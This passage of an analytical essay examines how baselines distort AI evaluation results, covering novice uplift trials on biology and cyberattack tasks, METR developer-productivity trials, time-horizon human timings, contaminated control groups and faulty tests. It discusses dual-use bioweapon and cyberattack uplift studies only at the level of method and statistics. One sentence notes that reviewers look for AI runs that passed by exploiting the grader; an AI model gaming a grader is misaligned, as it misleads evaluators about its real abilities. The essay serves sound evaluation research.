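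Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with AI models from the same period. They gave novices questions and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks to solve at a computer. Their main result was that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The underlying accuracies are about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, an uplift of 12 points and a ratio of about 3.4, not 4.16. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, which is how the paper labels the interval. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

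An odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but can be far from it when success is common. From a baseline of 50%, the same odds ratio of 4.16 would mean an accuracy of 81%, which is only 1.6 times the baseline. Reading it as "4.16 times more accurate" would imply an impossible accuracy of 208%.

Even the ratio of 3.4 looks large mainly because the baseline is small. The same 12 points on top of a 50% baseline would give a ratio of 1.24. A small baseline also makes the ratio sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the true baseline were 4%, the ratio would be about 4.3, and if it were 6%, about 2.8, while the uplift would change by only one point in either case. The control group may not have done much better than guessing. Some of the benchmarks ask people to pick out every true statement from a list, and a person who tossed a coin for each statement would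 get a list of four entirely right 6% of the time and a longer list almost never.

Points and ratios also rank the individual benchmarks differently.

| Benchmark | Without AI | With AI | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 points | 5.4 |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 points | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

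VCT has the highest ratio of the four and the smallest gain in points. On the last benchmark, the difference is small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help there because they gave both groups the research paper containing the key method. The control group started with much of what an AI would otherwise have found for the other group. Part of the instructions was also missing by accident, so the result is weak evidence of harm, but it shows how one document can change a baseline.

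The design is less rigorous than that of Hong and colleagues. Ten people without a science background did the short-answer benchmarks, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it in a fixed order. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general. Another 47 people, who had programming experience, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task.

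The control groups in both studies succeeded only 5% to 7% of the time, so the baselines can't explain why the results differ so much, but the tasks probably can. A person at a computer can copy a chatbot's correct answer into the answer box, while a person at a laboratory bench still has to carry out the procedure. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

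The novices at the computer might have scored higher if they had copied more of the AI's answers. On MBCT, another of the benchmarks, novices with AI got 25.3% right, while the best AI model alone got 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. The synergy ratio proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues is 0.51 on MBCT, which means that novices with AI scored about half as high as the AI alone.

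The novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% to the model's 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues credit the back-and-forth between people and models. But part of the lead may come from published answers, because some participants had found the benchmark's questions online. The researchers stopped collecting data for it early for that reason. The models working alone also answered from a single prompt, while the novices could use a version of Gemini that searches the web.

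Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but they also had more time. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

### Security trials and the problem of difficult tasks

The first well-known trials of this kind tested written plans. RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). Each team produced one plan, so the trial had 15 results, however many people took part. If the teams were divided evenly, the trial had a good chance of detecting only an effect of about one and a half standard deviations or more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty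 and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trial covered only models from the summer of 2023. In 2024, OpenAI published a study of written biology tasks, which Vaccaro and colleagues count among the studies with too few participants to detect effects that matter.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a larger study of attack planning with three groups. The first group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. The second group planned entirely without AI, and the third entirely with it. Comparing first-day plans shows how much AI helps people who start without a plan. Comparing the first group's two versions is meant to show how much AI improves an existing plan. The study confirmed a material uplift in one of four weapon categories.

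The comparison between the two versions is flawed because no group revised its plans without AI. Suppose a plan scores 40 after the first day and 50 after a second day of revision with AI, but would have scored 46 after a second day without it. The measured uplift is 10 points, but 6 of them come from the extra day. A fourth group that revised its plans with only a search engine would provide the right baseline.

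The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a later RAND trial on cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 people evenly into groups with and without AI. Most of the effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder challenges. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with a technical background.

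The 13-point gap is consistent with AI helping beginners most, but it is a difference between two differences, so it is noisy. If the participants were spread evenly over two skill levels, each combination of skill level and group would contain about 39 people. With success rates near 50%, the gap would have a standard error of about 16 points.

Aguirre and colleagues also report that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was again not statistically significant. Randomisation does not prevent bias in this comparison, because AI may change who finishes. If some slower people finish only because they have AI, their times raise the AI group's average and make the speedup look smaller than it is.

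Choosing how difficult to make the tasks is a recurring problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI and one of the five without it completed the task. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper says that one more person in the control group also succeeded, which would make two, but gives the total as three. The uplift after two attempts is therefore 40 percentage points if the correct total is two, or 20 if it is three.

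Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that almost nobody in the control group should be able to finish the task, since a high baseline leaves no room for uplift. They suggest making tasks harder, for instance with tighter time limits or mislabelled samples. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, so few people succeeded that the comparison had little power, and harm was nearly impossible to see. Adding obstacles that an AI is good at diagnosing would also raise the uplift by design. Counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, seems better, provided that the researchers choose the steps beforehand.

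### Experienced developers

Randomising tasks works well for programmers, who have a steady supply of them. METR researchers did this in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers list 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The outcome was the change in working time:

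time with AI allowed / time with AI forbidden − 1

The results here are changes in the time a task takes, so a negative number means a speedup. The developers predicted a change of −24%, but the actual change was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. At +19%, a task that would have taken two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

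Clamping the result would have put the time saved at zero and hidden the study's main finding, that the developers were slower with AI. They were slower even though they could leave the AI off whenever they expected it not to help, and they did not notice the slowdown. Clamping assumes that users can foresee perfectly when a tool will harm them and decline to use it. That assumption is hard to reconcile with this trial, at least for these people and the tools of early 2025.

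In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026). Working time changed by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). These estimates suggest a speedup, but a slowdown is also within both intervals.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

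Withholding tasks from the experiment can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of two kinds of task. The first kind takes four hours without AI and two with it, and the second takes two hours either way. AI then cuts the total time by a third. If the developer withholds half the tasks of the first kind, the measured cut is 25%. If they withhold all of them, it is zero. Fair coin flips do not prevent this, because randomisation balances only the tasks that enter the experiment.

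After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were also less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks in the control condition, its average time falls and AI looks less useful. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing people and tasks by giving more weight to those in the data that resemble them. Under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, it estimates a speedup of 20%, which its author does not offer as a best guess. Reweighting the submitted tasks cannot recover the effect of AI if it helps most on tasks that nobody submitted.

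### How the control group drifts

People in a control group can be exposed to AI through search engines. Becker and colleagues banned generative AI in the control condition but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. Zhang and colleagues told their participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries and every AI site they knew of, both on the participants' laptops and on the network.

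These choices affect the size of the uplift. In the running example, people with only the internet score 35% and people with the AI system score 58%. If search results with AI summaries raised the control group's score to 45%, the uplift would be 13 points instead of 23. The 23 points measure what AI adds to the tools people had before it, while the 13 points measure what a chatbot adds to the tools they have now.

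Some participants in the control group may also use AI in secret. If a share *c* of the group does so and benefits as much as the AI group, the measured uplift is (1 − *c*) times the true one, so it is closer to zero but has the same sign. For example, if 30% of the control group secretly uses AI, a true uplift of 20 points is measured as 14.

AI use in the internet group seems to have been a minor problem for Hong and colleagues. Four of the group's 76 people admitted to using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. If everyone answered honestly, the group used AI in no more than about 1.3% of its sessions. Zhang and colleagues logged all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most of the people doing written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage and had little reason to cheat.

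*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another account of the interviews with 16 trial researchers, collects ways to deal with covert use, including blocking sites, monitoring the control group, keeping the groups physically apart, and holding an "amnesty" after the trial in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers can then exclude those who did. But people who cheat may be the ones who were struggling, and removing them from the control group while similar people stay in the AI group would raise the baseline and lower the uplift. It is safest to report the result both with and without them. Hong and colleagues did this, and their conclusions did not change.

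Reliance on AI is harder to deal with than cheating. A programmer might have needed 60 minutes for a task before she had AI, and now need 40 with it and 80 without it because she is out of practice. AI halves the time she would need without it today, but saves only a third of the time she needed originally. Lost practice therefore makes AI look better, while the refusals and withheld tasks that METR observed make it look worse. A trial that starts today cannot separate the two effects without a record of how she worked before she had AI.

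Expectations may also affect the results, since people always know whether they have a chatbot. During the laboratory trial, the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group came to find it less helpful. A control group that feels disadvantaged may try less hard, though both groups in this trial reported similar effort.

### Comparing the remedies

**Restricted search** is the cleanest way to measure how much AI adds to earlier tools. It requires supervised rooms, locked-down laptops and participants who accept the rules, which is partly why such trials are expensive. The control group also differs from people outside the trial, who see AI summaries when they search. Restricted search is therefore a good baseline for measuring the total effect of AI, but a poor one for measuring the effect of one more release.

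METR is considering changes to address refusals rather than search. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the ones where AI helps most, but such tasks may not resemble their real work. Assigning each developer to one condition throughout would also remove the choice of tasks, but more developers would refuse and the trial would have less statistical power.

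A **three-arm design** tests people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. It separates what people contribute from what the AI could do alone, and so shows whether they are getting the most out of it. Zhang and colleagues measured an uplift of about 12 points overall, but the AI's scores when working alone suggest that novices who learn to rely on it more could gain considerably more on some benchmarks. This possible gain may matter more than the measured uplift to a safety team worried about next year's users.

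The AI-only arm is easy to repeat with each new model because it needs no participants. But it does not correct for contamination in the group without AI, and it is hard to add when the task requires manual work. The comparison is fair only if the AI has the same tools and time in both arms, which it did not in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

With **old timed data**, researchers don't need to find people willing to work without AI. They can have new participants use AI to do tasks that other people completed before chatbots existed. Habits formed since then can't have affected the old times. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences in skill, pay or motivation are counted as uplift. The tasks may also no longer resemble current work, and the solutions may be in the models' training data. Old data are more useful when they come from a well-documented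 control group, such as the one in the laboratory trial, because later researchers can recruit similar people and copy the conditions.

Asking people to imagine the baseline takes even less work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but when METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the gap is that AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose someone used to spend eight hours on an analysis. With AI, they finish it in four hours and spend the other four on a dashboard that would have taken 12 hours without AI. Doing both tasks without AI would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, which suggests a speedup of 2.5. But if the dashboard is worth little, the day's work is barely more valuable than before.

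There are good reasons to doubt the survey's figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's staff, who know about the developers' misjudgement in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR checked seven respondents who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. Surveys can show how opinions change over time, but they are a poor replacement for a control group when the same kind of people have already misjudged whether AI helped or hindered them.

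A trial with **the previous model as baseline** is the easiest to sustain, because everyone in it has AI. Few people would refuse to take part, and using the older model no longer breaks the rules. The trial measures the effect of an upgrade rather than of AI as a whole. The effects of successive upgrades can be added to get the total only if each trial uses comparable people and tasks, and the errors accumulate as well. If each comparison has a standard error of 5 points, the sum of six has a standard error of about 12.

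A trial can combine these baselines by having one group without AI, one with the older model and one with the new model. According to the METR post on the laboratory trial, most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Keeping the older model in the next trial would link the two sets of results, but only if that model has not changed. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed found that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

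## When the baseline is wrong

Let *b* be the true baseline, *s* the score with the system and *u* the true uplift, *s* − *b*. If an evaluator measures the baseline as *b* + *e*, the reported uplift is:

*s* − (*b* + *e*) = *u* − *e*

A baseline that is 6 points too high lowers the reported uplift by 6 points, even if the system worked perfectly. A baseline can be too high because members of the control group secretly used AI. If the baseline is 6 points too low, the reported uplift includes 6 points that the system didn't produce. Hugging Face set its baseline too low by assuming that every MMLU-Pro question has ten options.

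An uplift ratio is most sensitive to baseline errors when the baseline is small, as in the biology trials with novices. If the true baseline is *b* and the measured baseline is off by *e*, the reported ratio is the true ratio divided by 1 + *e*/*b*.

| True baseline | Score with the system | True ratio | Baseline measured 3 points too low | Baseline measured 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
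| 35% | 62% | 1.77 | 1.94 | 1.63 |
| 5% | 15% | 3.0 | 7.5 | 1.9 |

Normalised gain is most sensitive to errors in the baseline when the baseline is high. A system that raises a score from 90% to 95% has a normalised gain of 50%, but the result would be 62% if the baseline were measured 3 points too low and 29% if it were measured 3 points too high.

Clamping can remove the evidence that a baseline is wrong. Suppose someone testing the search tool from the running example copies the no-tool baseline from an easier version of the test, and records 78% instead of 48%. Without clamping, the reported uplift is 62 − 78, or −16 points. A search tool that the model doesn't have to use is unlikely to do that much harm, so the evaluator would look for a mistake. With clamping, the reported uplift is zero, which is normal for a useless tool, so nobody has a reason to check. Zero is closer than −16 to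 the true uplift of 14 points, but an evaluator who saw the −16 could have found the error and reported the 14. If the baseline is instead recorded as 18%, the uplift is +44 points with or without clamping, so clamping hides only errors that lower the measured uplift.

### Human times as a baseline

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent completes 50% of the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. The measure uses these human times as its scale rather than subtracting them as a baseline, so errors in them make the time horizon too long or too short.

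The 170 original tasks include spotting the shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds) and speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for a graphics processor (8 hours). Most of the longer ones come from a benchmark called HCAST. The method has five steps:

1. Time several people on each task and discard the runs that failed.
2. Take the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a few very slow runs than an ordinary average does.
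3. If nobody succeeded, use an estimate by a researcher or another expert.
4. Run the AI agent on each task about eight times and record each run as a pass or a fail.
5. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of a pass from the task's length.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length. If *t* is the length, *h* the agent's time horizon and *β* the steepness of the curve, the chance of a pass is:

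*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of passing is one half. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.8 would pass 75% of 30-minute tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it passes four times out of five, would be 21 minutes.

The formula depends only on the ratio *t*/*h*. If every human time were recorded as double its true value, the fitted horizon of every AI model would also double, and *β* would stay the same. The rate of progress would not change either, much as an error in a shared baseline cancels when an evaluator compares two systems.

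### Leaving out people who fail

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates a task's length, but counts an AI agent's failures in the agent's pass rate. Human failures are common. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 61% of human attempts at HCAST tasks succeeded, and only 110 of the 189 tasks had any successful human attempts.

Counting only the successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all professionals finish a task in 4 hours, while the other half would need 16 hours but stop after 8. The successful times give a length of 4 hours. If everyone had finished, the geometric mean would have been 8 hours. An AI agent that passes the task half the time therefore gets a horizon of 4 hours instead of 8, which understates its ability.

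Kwa and colleagues made this choice partly because counting failures properly would have required many more runs per task. They also wanted to exclude failures that have no parallel in AI models. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruption. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or quit early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues accept that their method underestimates AI models, especially on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time.

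Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human contractors, scoring them in the same way as the models, with failures counted. It was around 1.5 hours, although the contractors were paid for up to 8 hours per task and one would expect a horizon of about that length. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes and would have beaten them. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low, and they are probably right. But people were also more likely to stay with a task when it was going well, so the same scheme may have made the times for successful attempts too short.

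A compromise is to treat the length of a failed run as a lower limit, so if someone gives up after six hours, the task takes that person more than six hours. Medical researchers use this approach, called survival analysis, for patients who leave a study early. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR confirms that it would increase the estimated task lengths. The approach works well for people who ran out of time, but it would be wrong for people who quit early to earn more elsewhere, because when they quit depends partly on how hard they found the task.

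### Errors that make tasks look longer

Other errors make the AI look better than it is. The contractors had never seen the tasks before, whereas professionals usually work on something they know. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on real problems from that code. On the four problems with recorded times for both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Writing simple comments in ten files, for example, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93.

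The AI models did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Contractor times are therefore a reasonable baseline for judging whether an AI could replace a freelancer who is new to a project, but they are far too long for judging whether it could replace the maintainer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the human times are probably longer than an expert would need, while Kwa and colleagues warn that the times for long tasks may be too short. Both warnings can be correct, because the first compares the times with those of experts who know the project, and the second compares them with those of all the contractors who tried.

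The estimates for tasks that nobody completed also have problems. Such tasks made up 12% of the original set, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the current 228 tasks use an expert's value instead of measured times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is by someone who designed one of these tasks and had to recruit a tester for it. METR relied mainly on the hours the tester reported, and the contributor and the tester both earned more if that number was higher. The contributor trusts the tester but considers this a bad incentive.

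An error in the human baseline can make an AI look less capable than it is. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, people had eight hours to get the best result they could, and an AI run passes only if it matches their average score. Kwa and colleagues think the human scores may be too high because the people were allowed to use AI tools.

### Random error in the human times

In a note on its modelling choices, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful runs would put 80% of the resulting lengths within a factor of about 1.6.

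Random errors in the rated times bias the fit. A task rated at 20 hours is more likely to be a 10-hour task with an inflated time than a 40-hour task with a deflated one, because the set has few very long tasks. An AI that passes it gets too much credit. Random error also flattens the curve, because tasks with the same rated length differ more in true length. This lowers the 80% horizon of most models.

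To estimate the bias, METR added extra random error to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a data set without errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. The correction is very uncertain. When METR doubled the random error, the effect on the 50% horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. The correction made little difference to models older than Claude Opus 4.5. If it is roughly right, random error inflates the 50% horizons of the newest models most and makes recent progress look faster than it was.

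### Do the errors cancel in the trend?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's data on how long tasks take people is too poor to support any conclusion about the speed of AI progress. METR recruited most of the people through its employees' professional networks, and the average task has about three successful runs. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also paid them by the hour, which Witkin thinks gave them a reason to work slowly.

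The argument about pay is weaker than it looks. The contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour, and the fastest person on each task got a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time on the task. On a four-hour task, someone who works an extra hour earns one more hour's pay but risks losing a bonus worth four hours' pay. The extra hour is therefore worth it only if it reduces the chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. Someone who finishes early can also start another paid task. Witkin's point still holds for someone who has no chance of being fastest and no other work to start.

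People often reply to Witkin that errors in the scale do not affect the growth rate, which has been one doubling about every seven months since 2019. Witkin answers that the errors vary by task. If specialists would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, the true growth is slower than METR's estimate.

How much slower the true trend is depends on the range of task lengths in the data. According to METR's note on the limits of time horizons, task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. Suppose the shortest tasks are rated correctly, the longest are rated at three times their true length, and the error grows steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. The true range is then a factor of 3,333, and the doubling time is 7.9 months instead of 7. If the longest tasks are rated at ten times their true length, the doubling time is 9.3 months.

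Over a shorter period, the same error matters much more. A rise in the measured horizon from 1 hour to 10 hours, for example, is 3.3 doublings. If the 10-hour tasks really take 3.3 hours, the true rise is only 1.7 doublings, and progress was about half as fast as it looked. Most of the long tasks have no successful human run, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, a warning the METR note credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

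Witkin's critics also have evidence from other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, maths contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons were about 50 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. In a discussion below the essay at Transformer, Witkin replied that many of the human completion times are guesses and that the benchmarks share METR's flaws. He said the graph should not change anyone's mind about the speed of progress. That conclusion seems too strong for the six-year trend, which would still hold if the times for the longest tasks were wrong by a factor of ten. His objections are a much better argument against precise claims about the last year or two.

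Even accurate human times are an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI, because tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models from the models' own results. They found that difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

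The source of the human times can also change the answer to a research question. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) asks whether agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, as some analysts had concluded from METR's curves. METR's original data are evidence against this for five leading models, under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

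### Faulty tests and answer keys

A test that rejects correct answers lowers the score in both arms. Suppose a share *f* of the tasks fails every answer, and these tasks are otherwise no easier or harder than the rest. The scores become *s*(1 − *f*) and *b*(1 − *f*), so the reported uplift is:

*s*(1 − *f*) − *b*(1 − *f*) = *u*(1 − *f*)

A tool looks less useful or less harmful than it is. Tests that accept every answer shrink the uplift by the same factor, but the two faults affect the other measures differently. The table uses the search tool from the running example.

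| Tests | With the tool | Without it | Uplift | Ratio | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 62% | 48% | 14 points | 1.29 | 27% |
| One fifth reject every answer | 49.6% | 38.4% | 11.2 points | 1.29 | 18% |
| One fifth accept every answer | 69.6% | 58.4% | 11.2 points | 1.19 | 27% |

Errors in a multiple-choice answer key lower the reported uplift slightly more, because the right answer is marked wrong and a wrong one is marked right. With four options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three, the reported uplift is *u*(1 − 4*f*/3). If the key is wrong for a fifth of the questions, the 14-point uplift is reported as 10.3 points.

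Faulty tests can be common in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of them, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, but those 82 alone make up 16.4% of the 500. If each of them rejected every correct solution and the other problems were sound, a true uplift of 14 points would be reported as 11.7.

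The formula does not apply if the fault affects one arm more than the other. In SkillsBench, for example, some grading rules appeared only in the skills. If a tenth of the tests reject correct answers only when the agent lacks the tool, the baseline in the table falls to 43.2% and the uplift rises to 18.8 points.

Faulty tests can raise a model's 50% time horizon even though they lower its pass rate. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If a broken test caused some of those failures, it would have raised the model's horizon. At very high reliability, faulty tests lower the horizon instead. METR points out in its note on the limits of time horizons that if broken tasks cap every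 model's pass rate at 98%, every model's 99% horizon is zero.

### Failed and timed-out runs

If an evaluator treats runs that end without an answer differently in the two arms, the results can show an uplift even when the tool makes no difference. Suppose an agent runs 100 times with a tool and 100 times without it. In each arm, the server crashes in 10 runs and the agent passes 50 of the other 90. If the evaluator counts crashes as failures with the tool but drops them from the baseline, the scores are 50% and 55.6%, so the tool appears to lower the score by 5.6 points. With the opposite treatment, it would appear to raise the score by 5.6 points.

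Using the same rule in both arms removes this error, but the rule must also be suitable. Suppose the tool slows the agent, so that 20 of 100 runs hit the time limit with the tool and only 5 of 100 without it. In both arms, the agent passes 60% of the runs it finishes, which is 48 runs with the tool and 57 without it. Dropping the timeouts gives an uplift of zero, while counting them as failures gives −9 percentage points, which is the better answer for anyone who has to work within that time limit. Evaluators should therefore repeat runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a crashed server, and count runs in which the agent ran out of time as failures.

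METR restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks and checks whether the model's limit on text was large enough. Reviewers also look for runs that passed by exploiting the grader and change their scores where necessary. People in the baseline mostly had to stop at eight hours, according to the HCAST contributor, and the calculation excluded anyone who ran out of time. An AI run that ends without a correct answer still counts as a failure.

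### Remedies and their costs

**Rerunning the baseline** is the only remedy that replaces a wrong value with a better one. It is cheap when the baseline is an AI agent without a tool, but it can be very expensive with people. The human runs for the original time-horizon paper took 2,529 hours, which at $50 to $100 an hour comes to roughly $125,000 to $250,000 before bonuses. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the incomplete human baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years of staff time. If money is short, rerunning the longest tasks would help most, since they have the fewest successful runs and the most influence on the newest models' results.

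An evaluator who finds a faulty test can void the item in both arms. If the faulty items are otherwise typical, this restores the true uplift. Voiding them only for the system under test is worse than doing nothing. In the table above, the evaluator would then compare 62% with 38.4% and report an uplift of 23.6 points. If the old answers are still available for grading, repairing the test is better than voiding the item, because the benchmark keeps its size.

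An audit that looks only at failed answers will find tests that reject correct work but miss tests that accept bad work. OpenAI's choice of problems was sensible for finding unfair failures, but an audit also needs a random sample of passes to estimate the overall error.

Using the same rule for failures and timeouts takes almost no effort if the evaluator writes it down before the runs start. The rule is harder to apply to both people and AI agents, because a contractor may fail out of boredom, which has no equivalent for an agent. METR could publish time horizons calculated two ways, once with human failures left out and once with failed runs treated as lower limits on completion time, to show how much the choice matters.

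**Including the baseline's uncertainty in the result** shows how large the error could be, though it does not correct it. METR calculates its intervals by resampling groups of tasks, tasks and AI runs, but keeps the human times fixed. Witkin is right that this leaves out the uncertainty in those times. Kwa and colleagues tested random errors in the human times and found that they had little effect on the forecast, but independent errors partly average out over many tasks, and an error shared by all tasks would not.

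METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If all the human times could also be wrong together by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, again with 95% confidence, combining the two errors on a logarithmic scale would give an interval from about 1 hour 27 minutes to 24 hours. With a factor of 5, it would run from 44 minutes to 42 hours. Because the original interval is already so wide, a moderate shared error hardly changes it, but an error as large as the gap between contractors and maintainers would widen it considerably.

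Evaluators can also **report the result under several baselines**. This works best when people disagree about which baseline is right rather than about its value. The table does this for Claude Opus 4.6. The first three rows come from METR's fits, and the last two are the 12 hours multiplied by a ratio that METR reports.

| Human times | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
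| Corrected for random error | 7.6 hours |
| 25% longer, the effect of using ordinary averages | 15 hours |
| 5 to 18 times shorter, like the maintainers' times | 40 minutes to 2.4 hours |

The last row is probably too low, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, which reduces a maintainer's advantage. Even so, the choice of people changes the result far more than the choice of statistics. For this reason, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats the horizons it calculates for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles as summaries that depend on its human baseline, not as fixed properties of the models.

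The following table lists the main errors, with the remedy that best fits each one.

| Error | Direction | Who is charged or credited | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control group is tired or poorly motivated | Baseline too low | System credited | Rerun the baseline |
| The control group uses AI | Baseline too high | System charged | Block or monitor AI use, and report results with and without the people who used it |
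| The chance baseline assumes too many answer options | Baseline too low | System credited, weak models most | Average the chance of guessing right over the actual questions |
| Only the skill contains a grading rule | No-tool baseline too low | Skill credited | State the rule in both arms |
| People who fail are left out of the human times | Tasks rated too short | AI charged | Treat suitable failed runs as lower limits |
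| Contractors do not know the project | Tasks rated too long compared with experts | AI credited | Report horizons for both groups |
| Human times contain random error | Longest tasks rated too long | Strongest models credited | Collect more human runs and show a corrected estimate |
| Tests reject correct answers in both arms | Uplift too close to zero | Helpful tools charged, harmful tools credited | Repair the test or void the item in both arms |
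| Tests accept wrong answers in both arms | Uplift too close to zero | Helpful tools charged, harmful tools credited | Audit passes as well as failures |
| Crashed runs count as failures in one arm only | Score too low in that arm | System charged if the arm is its own, credited if it is the baseline | Repeat crashed runs in both arms |

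## Reporting raw scores with the baseline beside them

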